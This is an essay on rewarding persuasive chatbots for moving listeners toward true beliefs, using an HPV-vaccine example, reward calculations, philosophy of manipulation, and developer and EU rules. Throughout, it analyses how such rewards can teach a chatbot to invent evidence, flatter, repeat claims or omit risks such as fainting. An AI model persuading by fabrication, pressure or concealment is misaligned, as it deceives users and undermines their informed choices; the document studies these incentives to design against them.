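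The reward can discourage fabrication by also scoring beliefs about the supporting evidence. Suppose the chatbot can either explain the trials honestly or tell the mother, falsely, that her paediatrician has just had his daughters vaccinated.

| | Credence that the vaccine is safe (true) | Credence in the paediatrician story (false) | Reward for safety only | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
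| Before the conversation | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| After an honest account | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After the invented story | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The invented story gets a higher reward if only her belief about safety counts. If her belief about the paediatrician counts too, the story loses 0.7 on that claim and scores worse than saying nothing. Counting more claims would also penalize distorted evidence, such as describing a trial of 300 people as one of 30,000, as long as the trial's size was among them.

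A designer can't list beforehand every claim a model might make up, but a second model could extract the factual claims after each conversation and check them. Wei and colleagues' checking model already did something similar when it counted made-up claims. The reward also needs the listener's starting credence in each claim. The designer can get this for a simulated listener by asking a copy that hasn't had the conversation, but asking a real mother beforehand whether her paediatrician vaccinated his daughters might plant the idea.

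The wider reward works only as well as the fact-checking behind it. An Old Bailey prosecutor's claims can be compared with a complete list of evidence, but a fact-checking model usually cannot verify what a particular paediatrician did. The designer could treat unsupported claims as false, which would discourage most made-up claims but also some true ones that are hard to verify.

Counting every claim equally would also let a chatbot offset its falsehoods with truths, as the house seller's pitch did. Take the accuracy rates from Hackenburg and colleagues' GPT-4o conversations, and suppose that each claim moves the listener 0.3 toward believing it. A conversation with 25 claims, of which 62% are accurate, earns

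25 × 0.3 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 1.80

A conversation with 10 claims, of which 78% are accurate, earns

10 × 0.3 × (0.78 − 0.22) = 1.68

The longer conversation gets a higher reward even though it leaves the listener with nine or ten false beliefs instead of two. If false beliefs count double, the shorter conversation gets the higher reward, 1.02 compared with −1.05.

### Influence that leaves no false belief

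Even this wider reward would not penalize some means of persuasion. Suppose the chatbot tells the mother five times that the vaccine is safe, praises her for being a thoughtful parent and presses her to say that she agrees. People tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, so her credence may rise from 0.5 to 0.9. She has no false beliefs about any trial or doctor, and her beliefs about the claims on the list are as accurate as they would be after an honest explanation, so the chatbot gets the same reward.

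Pressure sometimes leaves a person with a false belief. If the chatbot falsely says that the clinic will run out of vaccine on Friday, the designer can count that as an error. But if the clinic does close its bookings on Friday, the chatbot can mention the deadline in every message without penalty.

The designer could test understanding as well as belief, by asking a mother to explain why she thinks the vaccine is safe and to judge a new rumour about it. She should be able to do both if she has understood the evidence, but probably couldn't do either if she has only heard the conclusion repeated.

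Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a test of this sort for maths tutors. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted a new problem that needed the same method. The researchers hid the tutor's messages, so the student could use only what it had written itself. A tutor could no longer raise its reward just by stating a solution.

Better testing changed some of the tutor's behavior. The finished version asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before training, although the reward didn't explicitly encourage this. But when the researchers left out a rule against giving away solutions, the tutor gave them away in 61% of conversations, and by this measure its students learned as much as they did with the rule. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a behavior that doesn't lower the reward. They therefore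 gave the tutor a fixed penalty whenever it made a factual error or handed over the solution, regardless of how much the student had learned.

The same is probably true of flattery, which many chatbots use even before persuasion training. With a test of understanding, the chatbot would no longer be rewarded for raising a mother's credence through flattery, but it could keep flattering her as long as it also explained the evidence. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalize flattery directly, and would first have to decide whether there is anything wrong with it when the belief is true.

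### When the truth makes tricks less useful

A truth-directed reward should reduce the need for tricks when the real evidence is strong and the listener responds to it. The Old Bailey prosecutor had to seek a conviction even when the evidence was poor, and in those cases invention may have been the only way to win. A model rewarded for moving jurors toward the correct verdict would usually be arguing for the side with better evidence. GPT-4 was in that position in the conspiracy experiments, with plenty of real counterevidence to offer.

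It also helps if listeners can catch invented evidence. Suppose an invented study raises a listener's credence by 0.3 if the listener believes it and lowers it by 0.5 if the listener finds out. Inventing a study then stops being worthwhile once the listener catches it more than 37.5% of the time. Designers could give a simulated listener a search tool or the full list of evidence, and they should not tell it that everything the persuader reveals is true.

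Tricks are more useful when the listener is stubborn. For years, doctors told parents to keep peanuts away from babies at risk of allergy. A large trial published in 2015 then found that giving these babies peanut products early greatly reduced their chance of becoming allergic. Suppose a parent who remembers the old advice has a credence of 0.1 in the new finding. An honest account of the trial might raise it to 0.4, while adding an invented story about a neighbour's child might raise it to 0.8, which adds 0.4 to the reward. With a parent who starts at 0.7, the honest account might raise credence to 0.95 and the invented story to 0.98, so lying adds only 0.03. The incentive to lie is strongest with the people furthest from the truth, whom a designer would most like to help.

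A counterintuitive truth can have the same effect on someone who isn't stubborn. The parent may be right to want more than one trial before abandoning advice that doctors repeated for years, but rewarding an AI for making the parent certain encourages it to overcome that caution.

A designer could reduce this pressure by rewarding the chatbot for bringing the parent to the credence that the real evidence supports. To estimate that credence, the designer could show all the evidence to a separate model that the chatbot never talks to. If the estimate were 0.7, the chatbot would lose reward for pushing the parent to 0.95. But if an honest account got the parent only to 0.4, the chatbot could still gain reward by inventing a neighbour to close the gap, so the designer would need to penalize the invention as well.

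## Whether leading someone to a true belief can be manipulation

A mother's credence that the HPV vaccine is safe is 0.5 when she starts talking to a chatbot and 0.8 when she finishes. The claim is true. The chatbot could have moved her in any of four ways:

- Sound statistics. It explains that large studies compared vaccinated girls with unvaccinated ones and found serious illness about equally common in both groups. It also mentions that the injection makes some teenagers faint.
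- Mere repetition. It tells her five times that the vaccine is safe and gives no evidence.
- An invented anecdote. It tells her that her own paediatrician has just had his three daughters vaccinated.
- Silence about a minor risk. It gives her the same statistics but leaves out the fainting, because she might take that as a sign of danger.

If the reward counts only her belief about safety, all four conversations earn 0.3. Most people would object to the invented paediatrician, but few to the statistics. Repetition and silence are harder to judge, because the chatbot says nothing false in either case.

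Manipulation toward truth means instilling an accurate belief by means that would count as manipulative if the belief were false. If the vaccine were dangerous and its manufacturer used the same methods to sell it, most people would call the repetition, the anecdote and the silence manipulative. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that the vaccine is actually safe.

### What repetition does to true claims

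The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to believe repeated statements. Psychologists have mostly studied it with trivia and fake news, but Unkelbach and Speckmann (2021), in *Mere Repetition Increases Belief in Factually True COVID-19-Related Information*, tested it with true statements that mattered to people. In two experiments with 398 participants in total, repetition raised belief in facts about the pandemic, especially little-known ones.

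That difference is a problem for anyone who hopes to use repetition to spread true beliefs. False claims are more likely than true ones to be new to people, so Unkelbach and Speckmann expect repetition to increase belief in false claims more. A mother has probably heard many times that vaccines are safe, so telling her again may add little to her belief, while repeating a rumour that is new to her could add more.

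The wider evidence doesn't settle whether Unkelbach and Speckmann are right. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report inflated effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The increase was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But researchers usually pick statements that participants are unlikely to know are true or false, which removes the difference in familiarity that Unkelbach and Speckmann had in mind.

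Repetition also affects people's judgments much less than their existing ability to tell true statements from false ones. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, participants rated true statements as more accurate than false ones, and that gap was about ten times the gap between repeated and new statements. In an experiment with invented vaccine headlines, described in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, seeing anti-vaccine headlines several times instead of once raised their average accuracy rating from 2.18 to 2.56. Ratings of pro-vaccine headlines rose only from 2.47 to 2.63, which could be chance, and the extra exposure had no matching effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore a generous estimate of repetition's effect. More repetitions do have a larger effect,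 according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, and a chatbot can easily repeat a statement many times.

*People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, 2024) reports that people underestimate this influence more for themselves than for others. In *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024), 773 people saw trivia statements and later said which ones they had known before the experiment. They were more likely to claim prior knowledge of statements they had just seen, and they also came up with sources for that knowledge. A mother who hears five times that a vaccine is safe may leave thinking she always knew it, perhaps from her doctor. She would then have a false belief about her own past, which no designer would think to include in a list of claims about vaccines.

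Judging whether a statement is true on first seeing it weakens the effect of repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 when participants did this, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. So when a chatbot first makes a claim, it could protect the mother from its own repetition by asking whether the claim sounds right to her, but a reward for her final belief would discourage it from asking.

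### Breakey's objection to well-meant silence

The philosopher Hugh Breakey has examined the fourth case, silence, most closely. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines "rational manipulation" by five conditions:

1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader sincerely holds the claim to be true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
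4. The persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

This definition fits silence about fainting well. The chatbot that repeats itself and the one that invents a paediatrician can fall outside it, because neither has to be hiding a fact. But Breakey doesn't suggest that everything outside the definition is acceptable.

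The fourth condition allows ordinary editing. A doctor with ten minutes can focus on the most important evidence and put the best arguments first. But lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for omitting evidence as the conversation gets longer, and a chatbot seldom runs out of time. Mentioning the fainting only in small print, so that she'll miss it, still counts as hiding it.

The fifth condition depends on what the mother expects. People expect a salesperson to praise the product and a lawyer to argue for one side, so they can allow for it. Breakey thinks doctors are in an ambiguous position, because patients expect them to recommend treatments but also to disclose whatever a patient would want to know before agreeing. A vaccine chatbot is in the same position, or a worse one if its operator describes it as neutral, as the researchers in the HPV trial did.

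Whether a chatbot can leave something out "deliberately" is less clear. If training has taught it to avoid the subject of fainting, nobody may ever have decided to hide that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several ways to treat software that tries different messages and keeps whichever work. One is to say that manipulation requires intent, so the software doesn't manipulate anyone. Another, based on work by Michael Klenk, defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. Klenk's definition suits this case better, because a designer who rewards a chatbot only for the listener's final belief has ignored the method, whether or not anyone meant to conceal a side effect.

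Breakey has three objections to rational manipulation, all based on autonomy. The first is about consent. Persuaders are more convincing when they seem to be giving the whole picture, but a mother deciding about her daughter would want to hear everything she considers relevant, and she hasn't agreed to hear less. Breakey uses a "sunlight test" to check whether the method would still work if it were done openly. If a chatbot told the mother it was withholding a side effect in case she overreacted, that would probably frighten her more than the side effect would.

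Breakey's objection from epistemic autonomy is that people can weigh reasons for themselves, so a persuader should supply the reasons and let them do it. If a chatbot convinces a woman that a vaccine is safe by hiding that it can cause fainting, it treats her as someone who would reason badly and does part of her reasoning for her. She may drop her new belief if she hears about the fainting from someone else. She has also missed a chance to learn that a vaccine can have a minor side effect and still be safe, so the next rumour may alarm her just as much. Drawing on a distinction from fellow philosopher David Godden, Breakey concludes that her beliefs have improved but her ability to manage them has got worse.

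The objection from personal autonomy would apply even if the chatbot reasoned far better than the user. The choice is the user's, and it is less their own if someone else has deliberately shaped the beliefs behind it. Breakey adds that many people value working things out for themselves, regardless of whether they get the right answer.

Defenders of silence have replies, and Breakey answers three of them. One is that people already accept plenty of persuasion that has nothing to do with reasons, such as jingles and attractive models in advertisements. Breakey's answer is that people expect those and can step back to think, whereas missing evidence spoils the thinking itself. A second is that adults are responsible for their own beliefs, and the mother could have looked up the side effects. But she has little reason to look if she thinks she has heard the full story. (If she already knew about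 the fainting, Breakey agrees that leaving it out wouldn't be manipulation.)

The third reply is that true beliefs matter, here because the vaccine prevents cancer. Breakey allows that this could justify manipulation in a rare emergency, but denies that good results ordinarily justify overriding someone's autonomy. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences will want a stronger argument, because even a few more vaccinations per thousand would prevent deaths. For them, the answer depends on whether silence increases vaccination in the long run. Suppose it persuades an extra 100 parents out of 1,000. If 200 of the 1,000 later find out, and half of those refuse the next vaccine when they would otherwise have accepted it, the 100 refusals cancel the gain.

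Another, simpler objection is that Breakey's definition treats the hidden fact as something that might mislead, when the mother could use it. Nurses often ask teenagers to sit for about 15 minutes after the injection so that they don't fall and hurt themselves. If the mother doesn't know this fact, she will still be right about the vaccine but less able to look after her daughter.

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

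The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most philosophers' general accounts of manipulation into three groups, which define it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking the person, or putting the person under pressure. Which of the four conversations count as manipulation depends on the account used.

| | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound statistics | No | No | No |
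| Mere repetition | Yes, if hidden influence is enough | Probably | Only if it becomes nagging |
| Invented paediatrician | Yes, if hidden influence is enough | Yes | No |
| Silence about fainting | Yes, if hidden influence is enough | Disputable | No |

Taken literally, bypassing reason would mean something like hypnosis or a subliminal message, and none of the four conversations involves anything like that. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a looser version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The mother hears every repetition, but she doesn't notice how the repetition affects her. She also can't tell that the paediatrician story is false or that the chatbot has left out the fainting. But this account has difficulty with some familiar kinds of manipulation that aren't hidden, such as a teenager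 openly nagging for a new phone.

On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. The paediatrician story produces such a state, even though the belief it leads to is true. The philosopher Claudia Mills has a version that helps with repetition, in which a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Hearing a claim a fifth time from the same speaker is a bad reason to believe it more. Silence is the hardest case for these accounts, because the statistics are good reasons and the conclusion is true. The faulty belief would have to be "I've now heard everything that matters", and whether she forms it depends on how the chatbot presents itself.

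Pressure accounts of manipulation address a different kind of case. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes it clear that they'll be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in without being convinced. This kind of compliance can distort measurements of belief. A mother under pressure may say she agrees while her private credence stays at 0.5. The reward will favour pressure if the designer relies on what she tells the chatbot, but pressure may earn no reward if she reports her credence privately afterwards.

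Some of these definitions apply even when the outcome is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, as when a mother has her daughter vaccinated because of an imaginary paediatrician.

Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it was wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would forgive Irving but still prefer that he had found another way. On that view, a chatbot with sound statistics to offer has little excuse for manipulating someone instead, though it has a better one if the statistics have already failed to persuade them.

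Two recent accounts are more lenient. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people often use it to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. By Gibert's test, silence would be wrong if the mother has a right to know about side effects, as patients usually do. It's harder to identify a right that five repetitions would infringe, so repetition might be annoying but not wrong.

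### The case for steering people toward the truth

A judge may keep facts about a defendant's past misconduct out of a trial because jurors would give them too much weight. Alvin Goldman, whose measure of truth-possession resembles the truth-directed reward, used such rules in 1991 to defend what he called epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how someone inquires, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Goldman saw that this seems to conflict with the principle that people should use all the evidence they have, but that principle is about evidence they already have. It doesn't require others to give them everything, particularly if they are likely to misjudge it.

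This is probably the best defence of silence. Fainting is like the defendant's record because it's true and a nervous parent may give it far too much weight. Breakey replies that jurors know the rules keep some evidence from them, so nobody is misleading them about what they've heard. A chatbot could meet that standard by telling parents at the start that it leaves out minor side effects unless they ask. Many parents would then ask, which suggests they hadn't consented to the silence. Jurors also have a duty to get it right because they are deciding someone else's fate, while the mother is deciding about her own daughter.

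Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism* adds that people overrate their own reasoning and so won't volunteer for restrictions that would improve it, which means somebody else may have to impose them. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that drug researchers run randomized trials. Breakey answers that researchers who seek approval for a drug know about the requirement and accept it. Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that such interference doesn't threaten personal autonomy, because people here want true beliefs as a means to something else, such as safe drugs. Breakey replies that this depends on what the person affected values. Some mothers would say they only want the right answer, and others would resent not being allowed to work it out.

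Ahlstrom-Vij, though, holds that interference is justified only if the evidence makes it very likely that everyone affected will end up better off in what they believe. Staying silent about fainting doesn't meet this condition for parents whose daughters are prone to it. A truth-directed reward has no such condition because it is an average. Overconfidence is also a problem for persuaders. Breakey points out that they have the same biases as their audience, including a tendency to think that other people are easily fooled.

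Stephen John goes further, arguing that experts may hide some of their methods because their duty to the public is to improve what it believes. His example is the "climategate" affair, in which leaked emails between climate scientists led many people to doubt global warming. John thinks the emails showed fairly normal science, which looked scandalous only because most people have an idealized picture of how scientists work. Breakey objects that John's policy would itself have to be secret, whereas a lawyer's duty to keep secrets is public knowledge. John admits that the policy could also backfire by strengthening the public's idealized picture of science.

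Neil Levy defends nudges, a gentler kind of influence that changes how a choice is presented without taking any option away, for example by making a pension plan the default. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues against critics who say nudges bypass reason. He thinks well-designed nudges give people reasons, which they respond to without much conscious thought. *Nudges in a post-truth world* proposes that a mental process counts as part of reasoning if it reliably supports better deliberation. Judging a statement by its source meets that standard, so if a mother trusts her paediatrician more than she trusts the government, letting her hear the statistics from the paediatrician isn't a trick.

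Levy's argument applies to real reasons that someone presents well, and neither repetition nor the invented anecdote is a real reason. Trusting familiar claims is often sensible, because a claim that someone has heard from many separate people is more likely to be true than one they've never heard. But five statements from one chatbot still come from one source. By repeating itself, the chatbot imitates the sign of truth that the mother responds to, much as the invented anecdote imitates a doctor's real opinion. Levy's argument also does little to defend silence, which takes a reason away.

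Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replies to a critic that such nudges may threaten autonomy, but only when people use them in certain ways and circumstances. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes one of those ways. A designer can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them where the designer wants. For example, a vaccine company could have a mother's trusted paediatrician show her accurate statistics, all about its own brand. She would reason well and buy the product the company wanted her to buy.

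Thomas Grundmann argues that nudging is not only permissible but can also give people knowledge. This is easiest to accept for those who think knowledge depends on how reliably a belief was formed, not on whether the believer can explain it. People know their own birthdays, for example, because someone told them. If a chatbot repeats only claims that highly accurate labels mark as true, the repetition will lead people to the truth very reliably, even though they could say little to support their beliefs.

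That is a respectable defence of repetition and perhaps of silence. It works less well for the invented paediatrician, because the mother would be inferring a true conclusion from a false premise, and most philosophers deny that this gives knowledge. It also makes her knowledge depend on the labels. If the certifier is careless or captured, she experiences exactly the same conversation but gains no knowledge from it.

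### What the mother doesn't get

Plato's *Meno* asks why knowledge is worth more than a correct opinion. Socrates imagines a man who has never been to Larissa but happens to be right about which road leads there. He would guide travellers just as well as someone who knew the way. Likewise, a vaccine protects a girl equally well whatever her mother's reasons for having her vaccinated.

Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures were so lifelike that they ran away unless tied down. He says that working out why an opinion is true ties it down. If this means that unexplained beliefs fade sooner, the evidence is mixed. Ye, Attali and colleagues still found a repetition effect of 0.25 more than a week after people first saw a statement. In the HPV trial, the chatbots' effect on parents' intentions had disappeared after 15 days, although their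 conversations had included some evidence.

The comparison is more convincing if the belief runs away because it is challenged. Suppose the mother hears at the school gate that a girl collapsed after her injection. If the chatbot gave her the full statistics, she already knows that this happens and that it isn't a sign of serious illness. If it left out fainting, she may wonder what else it left out and start to doubt the statistics too. If it only repeated itself, she has no evidence to weigh against the story. If it invented the paediatrician's daughters, she might mention them at her next appointment and learn that he has none.

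She also can't tell a well-aimed trick from a badly aimed one. A study is worth citing because it would probably have come out differently if the vaccine were dangerous. Suppose a large study would find no extra illness 95% of the time if the vaccine is safe, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Bayes's rule then takes her from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90

A chatbot can just as easily repeat "it's safe" five times if the vaccine is dangerous. If she is equally likely to hear the repetition either way, the same formula leaves her probability at 0.5. Any increase beyond that is unjustified, even though it brings her closer to the truth.

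A defender of repetition could answer that this chatbot wouldn't have repeated the claim if it were false, because its training rewarded it for following accurate labels. That's a fair point about the whole system. If the mother knew that the chatbot was right 95% of the time, hearing it say "safe" once would give her good reason to believe it. But hearing it four more times would add nothing, and repetition can't show her how accurate the labels are. Repetition can instil false beliefs as well as true ones, so whether she ends up with a true one depends entirely on the certifier, whose work she can't check from inside the conversation.

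This matters more when she talks to several chatbots. Suppose 95% of the claims made by a health service's chatbot are true, but only half of those made by a supplement seller's chatbot are. Both rely on repetition, and she comes to believe 100 claims from each. About 73% of those beliefs are true, and she can't improve on that by paying closer attention, because repetition feels the same from either chatbot. If both gave evidence instead, and she rejected half the false claims as a result, 84% of what she believed would be true.

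Half may be optimistic. In the British experiments on political persuasion, people mostly couldn't tell which of a chatbot's claims were false, and invented statistics look just like real ones. The argument therefore counts against unchecked statistics as well as repetition. But unlike five repetitions of a claim, a real study has a name, so the mother can look it up or show it to her doctor. If she does that a few times and finds that the chatbot described the studies accurately, she has a reason of her own to trust it.

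## Rules that limit the means of persuasion

A designer can reward a chatbot for moving people's beliefs toward the truth and still forbid some means of persuasion, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, the chatbot could try to bring a mother closer to the truth about a vaccine, but it couldn't invent a paediatrician to persuade her, even if that would work better than anything honest it could say.

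### Constraints and penalties

A rule that limits the means of persuasion can be a penalty, which the designer subtracts from the reward, or a hard constraint, which no gain in accuracy can outweigh. Suppose one parent starts with a credence of 0.5 that a vaccine is safe, another starts at 0.1, and the penalty for inventing evidence is 0.5.

| | Parent who starts at 0.5 | Parent who starts at 0.1 |
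|---|---|---|
| Honest account | Reaches 0.8, reward 0.30 | Reaches 0.3, reward 0.20 |
| Invented paediatrician, no penalty | Reaches 0.9, reward 0.40 | Reaches 0.9, reward 0.80 |
| Invented paediatrician, with penalty | Reward −0.10 | Reward 0.30 |

The penalty keeps the chatbot honest with the first parent. With the second, lying still increases the total reward, because the invention adds 0.60 and the penalty subtracts only 0.50. In the Old Bailey experiment, where the penalty was 0.3, a lie could likewise increase the total reward if it added more than 0.3.

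A hard constraint ranks every conversation that uses a forbidden means below every conversation that doesn't. The chatbot then does best by being honest with both parents, and the second parent stays at 0.3 when she could have reached 0.9. The people who lose out under this rule are mostly those who are badly mistaken.

A large enough penalty for lying has the same effect as a constraint. On a single claim, the rewards for two conversations with the same parent can differ by at most 1 under linear distance, so a penalty above 1 always outweighs the gain from lying. If the reward is a sum over ten claims, the difference can be as large as 10, so adding claims without raising the penalty may make lying worthwhile again.

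The main argument for a hard constraint is that truth labels can be wrong. If lying is only penalized, a wrong label can make it worthwhile for the chatbot to lie to the mother to move her toward a false belief. A ban on inventing evidence applies whatever the label is.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

The designer also has to decide which means of persuasion to forbid. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the persuasion leads to. For example, an AI might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from how the AI persuades. If it bypasses someone's reasoning or exploits a bias, it damages their autonomy even if the result is good. Rational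 persuasion can cause only outcome harm, while manipulation can cause both.

An argument counts as rational persuasion only if the listener can follow it. A chatbot that warned the mother about "vasovagal syncope" and never used the word "fainting" would probably fail this test.

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by their risk of harm. They say the ranking isn't exact and invite others to challenge it.

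| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, pretending to be human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, pressure to conform | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
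| Personalisation | Adapting to someone's views, mood or personality | Lower |

This list is too broad to use as a set of bans, and it was never meant as one. It includes politeness, and El-Sayed and colleagues think that fitting a sound argument to the listener can be part of persuading well. It also conflicts with the list Wei and colleagues used, in which anchoring and compliments are acceptable. Two designers with identical truth labels could therefore train quite different chatbots if they followed different lists.

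El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because people agree about it more than about outcomes, and partly because manipulated people tend to make worse decisions. If the labels are accurate, the second reason is weaker because the manipulation leads to true beliefs, but the first still applies.

They also quote a definition of deception as inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". This definition arguably doesn't cover a chatbot that invents a paediatrician to correct a mother's mistake, because the chatbot is pursuing only the truth. Their own definition of manipulation does cover this case, because it includes misrepresenting information and makes no exception for good aims. But they accept the common view that other moral reasons can sometimes outweigh the wrong of manipulation, which fits a penalty on manipulation better than a hard constraint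 against it.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the January 2026 version moved from a simple list of principles toward teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. Teaching reasons could help the model judge subtle means of persuasion, since no list will name them all. It also makes compliance harder to judge from outside, because people can more easily disagree about what a reason implies than about whether a model broke a specific rule.

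Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour and requires any other training to be consistent with its letter and spirit. That requirement would apply to a reward for moving beliefs toward truth. If the reward taught Claude to influence people in ways the constitution rules out, Anthropic would have to change it. But someone would first have to notice the conflict, which a score based on listeners' final beliefs wouldn't reveal.

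The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since updated the document, and its *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 change to how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

The October version restricts persuasion itself as well as the means. Under it, the model should support people's explorations without trying to influence their conclusions, whereas a truth-directed reward encourages the model to influence them. The model may say that a theory has no evidence behind it, but even then it shouldn't try to persuade the user. It may persuade people who ask. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the model should make the case for taxes.

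By default, the model also may not lie or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The ban covers white lies. In one example, the model may not falsely reassure a user who has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. But a developer can override this default with an explicit instruction. In another example, a chatbot should obey a developer who tells it to deflect questions about which model it runs on. OpenAI reserves its "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override, mostly for matters such as catastrophic risk, physical harm and illegal conduct.

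Honesty is therefore not a hard constraint in the Model Spec, though OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty default, so a chatbot that had merely learned from its reward to avoid mentioning fainting would be breaking it.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

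1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

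The fourth condition leaves most manipulation toward truth outside the ban. The main harms that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic, so damage to autonomy alone isn't enough. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act requires a serious outcome harm as well as a process harm. For example, a mother who has her daughter vaccinated because of an imaginary paediatrician has made a decision that protects the girl. The third condition also excludes cases where the mother changes her mind but doesn't act, because she hasn't made a decision.

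In a very similar example from the Commission, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. A penalty follows the same reasoning, since it allows the means if the result is good enough.

Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also concludes that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation for the user's benefit, but for a different reason. It argues that the prohibition applies only if the provider or deployer intends to cause harm. But the guidelines explicitly cover systems that learn manipulative or deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning without anyone intending it, which is how a truth-directed reward would produce them.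 The conclusion mostly holds, but it depends on there being no significant harm rather than on good intentions.

A true belief can still lead to significant harm. Exercise is good for people, but the guidelines would ban a well-being chatbot that exploited users' vulnerabilities and drove some of them to exercise without rest until they had heart attacks. Leaving out the risk of fainting could also matter legally if a girl stood up too soon after her injection, fainted and fractured her skull. The Commission doesn't count bruises as significant harm, at least when they affect few people and nobody especially vulnerable. If a claim labelled true is actually false, the ban could apply in the ordinary way, because the chatbot would be manipulating people into believing something false.

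The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states have also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026.

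### Applying the rules to three cases

In each of these cases, the claim that the vaccine is safe is true, and nobody comes to significant harm.

| | El-Sayed and colleagues | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "it's safe" five times | Unclear | Unclear | Outside the ban |
| Inventing the paediatrician | Manipulation, higher risk | Forbidden unless someone explicitly instructs it | Deceptive, but outside the ban |
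| Leaving out the fainting | Cherry-picking, intermediate risk | Probably forbidden unless someone explicitly instructs it | Possibly deceptive, but outside the ban |

Repetition is the hardest case for all three. El-Sayed and colleagues mention it only as a way to exaggerate small dangers, and the chatbot is doing the reverse. The Model Spec forbids "psychological manipulation" but sets no limit on repetition, and a teacher who repeats the main point of a lesson isn't manipulating anyone. Under the Act, repetition could count as a technique that exploits a cognitive bias, but the Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, and the measured effect of repetition is small.

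Whether a chatbot may leave out the risk of fainting depends on which facts matter. The mother needs to know about it so she can keep her daughter seated after the vaccination. That makes it hard to argue that the omission doesn't "materially" change her understanding, even though fainting does not change whether the vaccine is safe. The Commission's guidelines support telling her, because under them an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each choice. They also cite a court ruling that accurate information can mislead people if it is presented in a distorting way.

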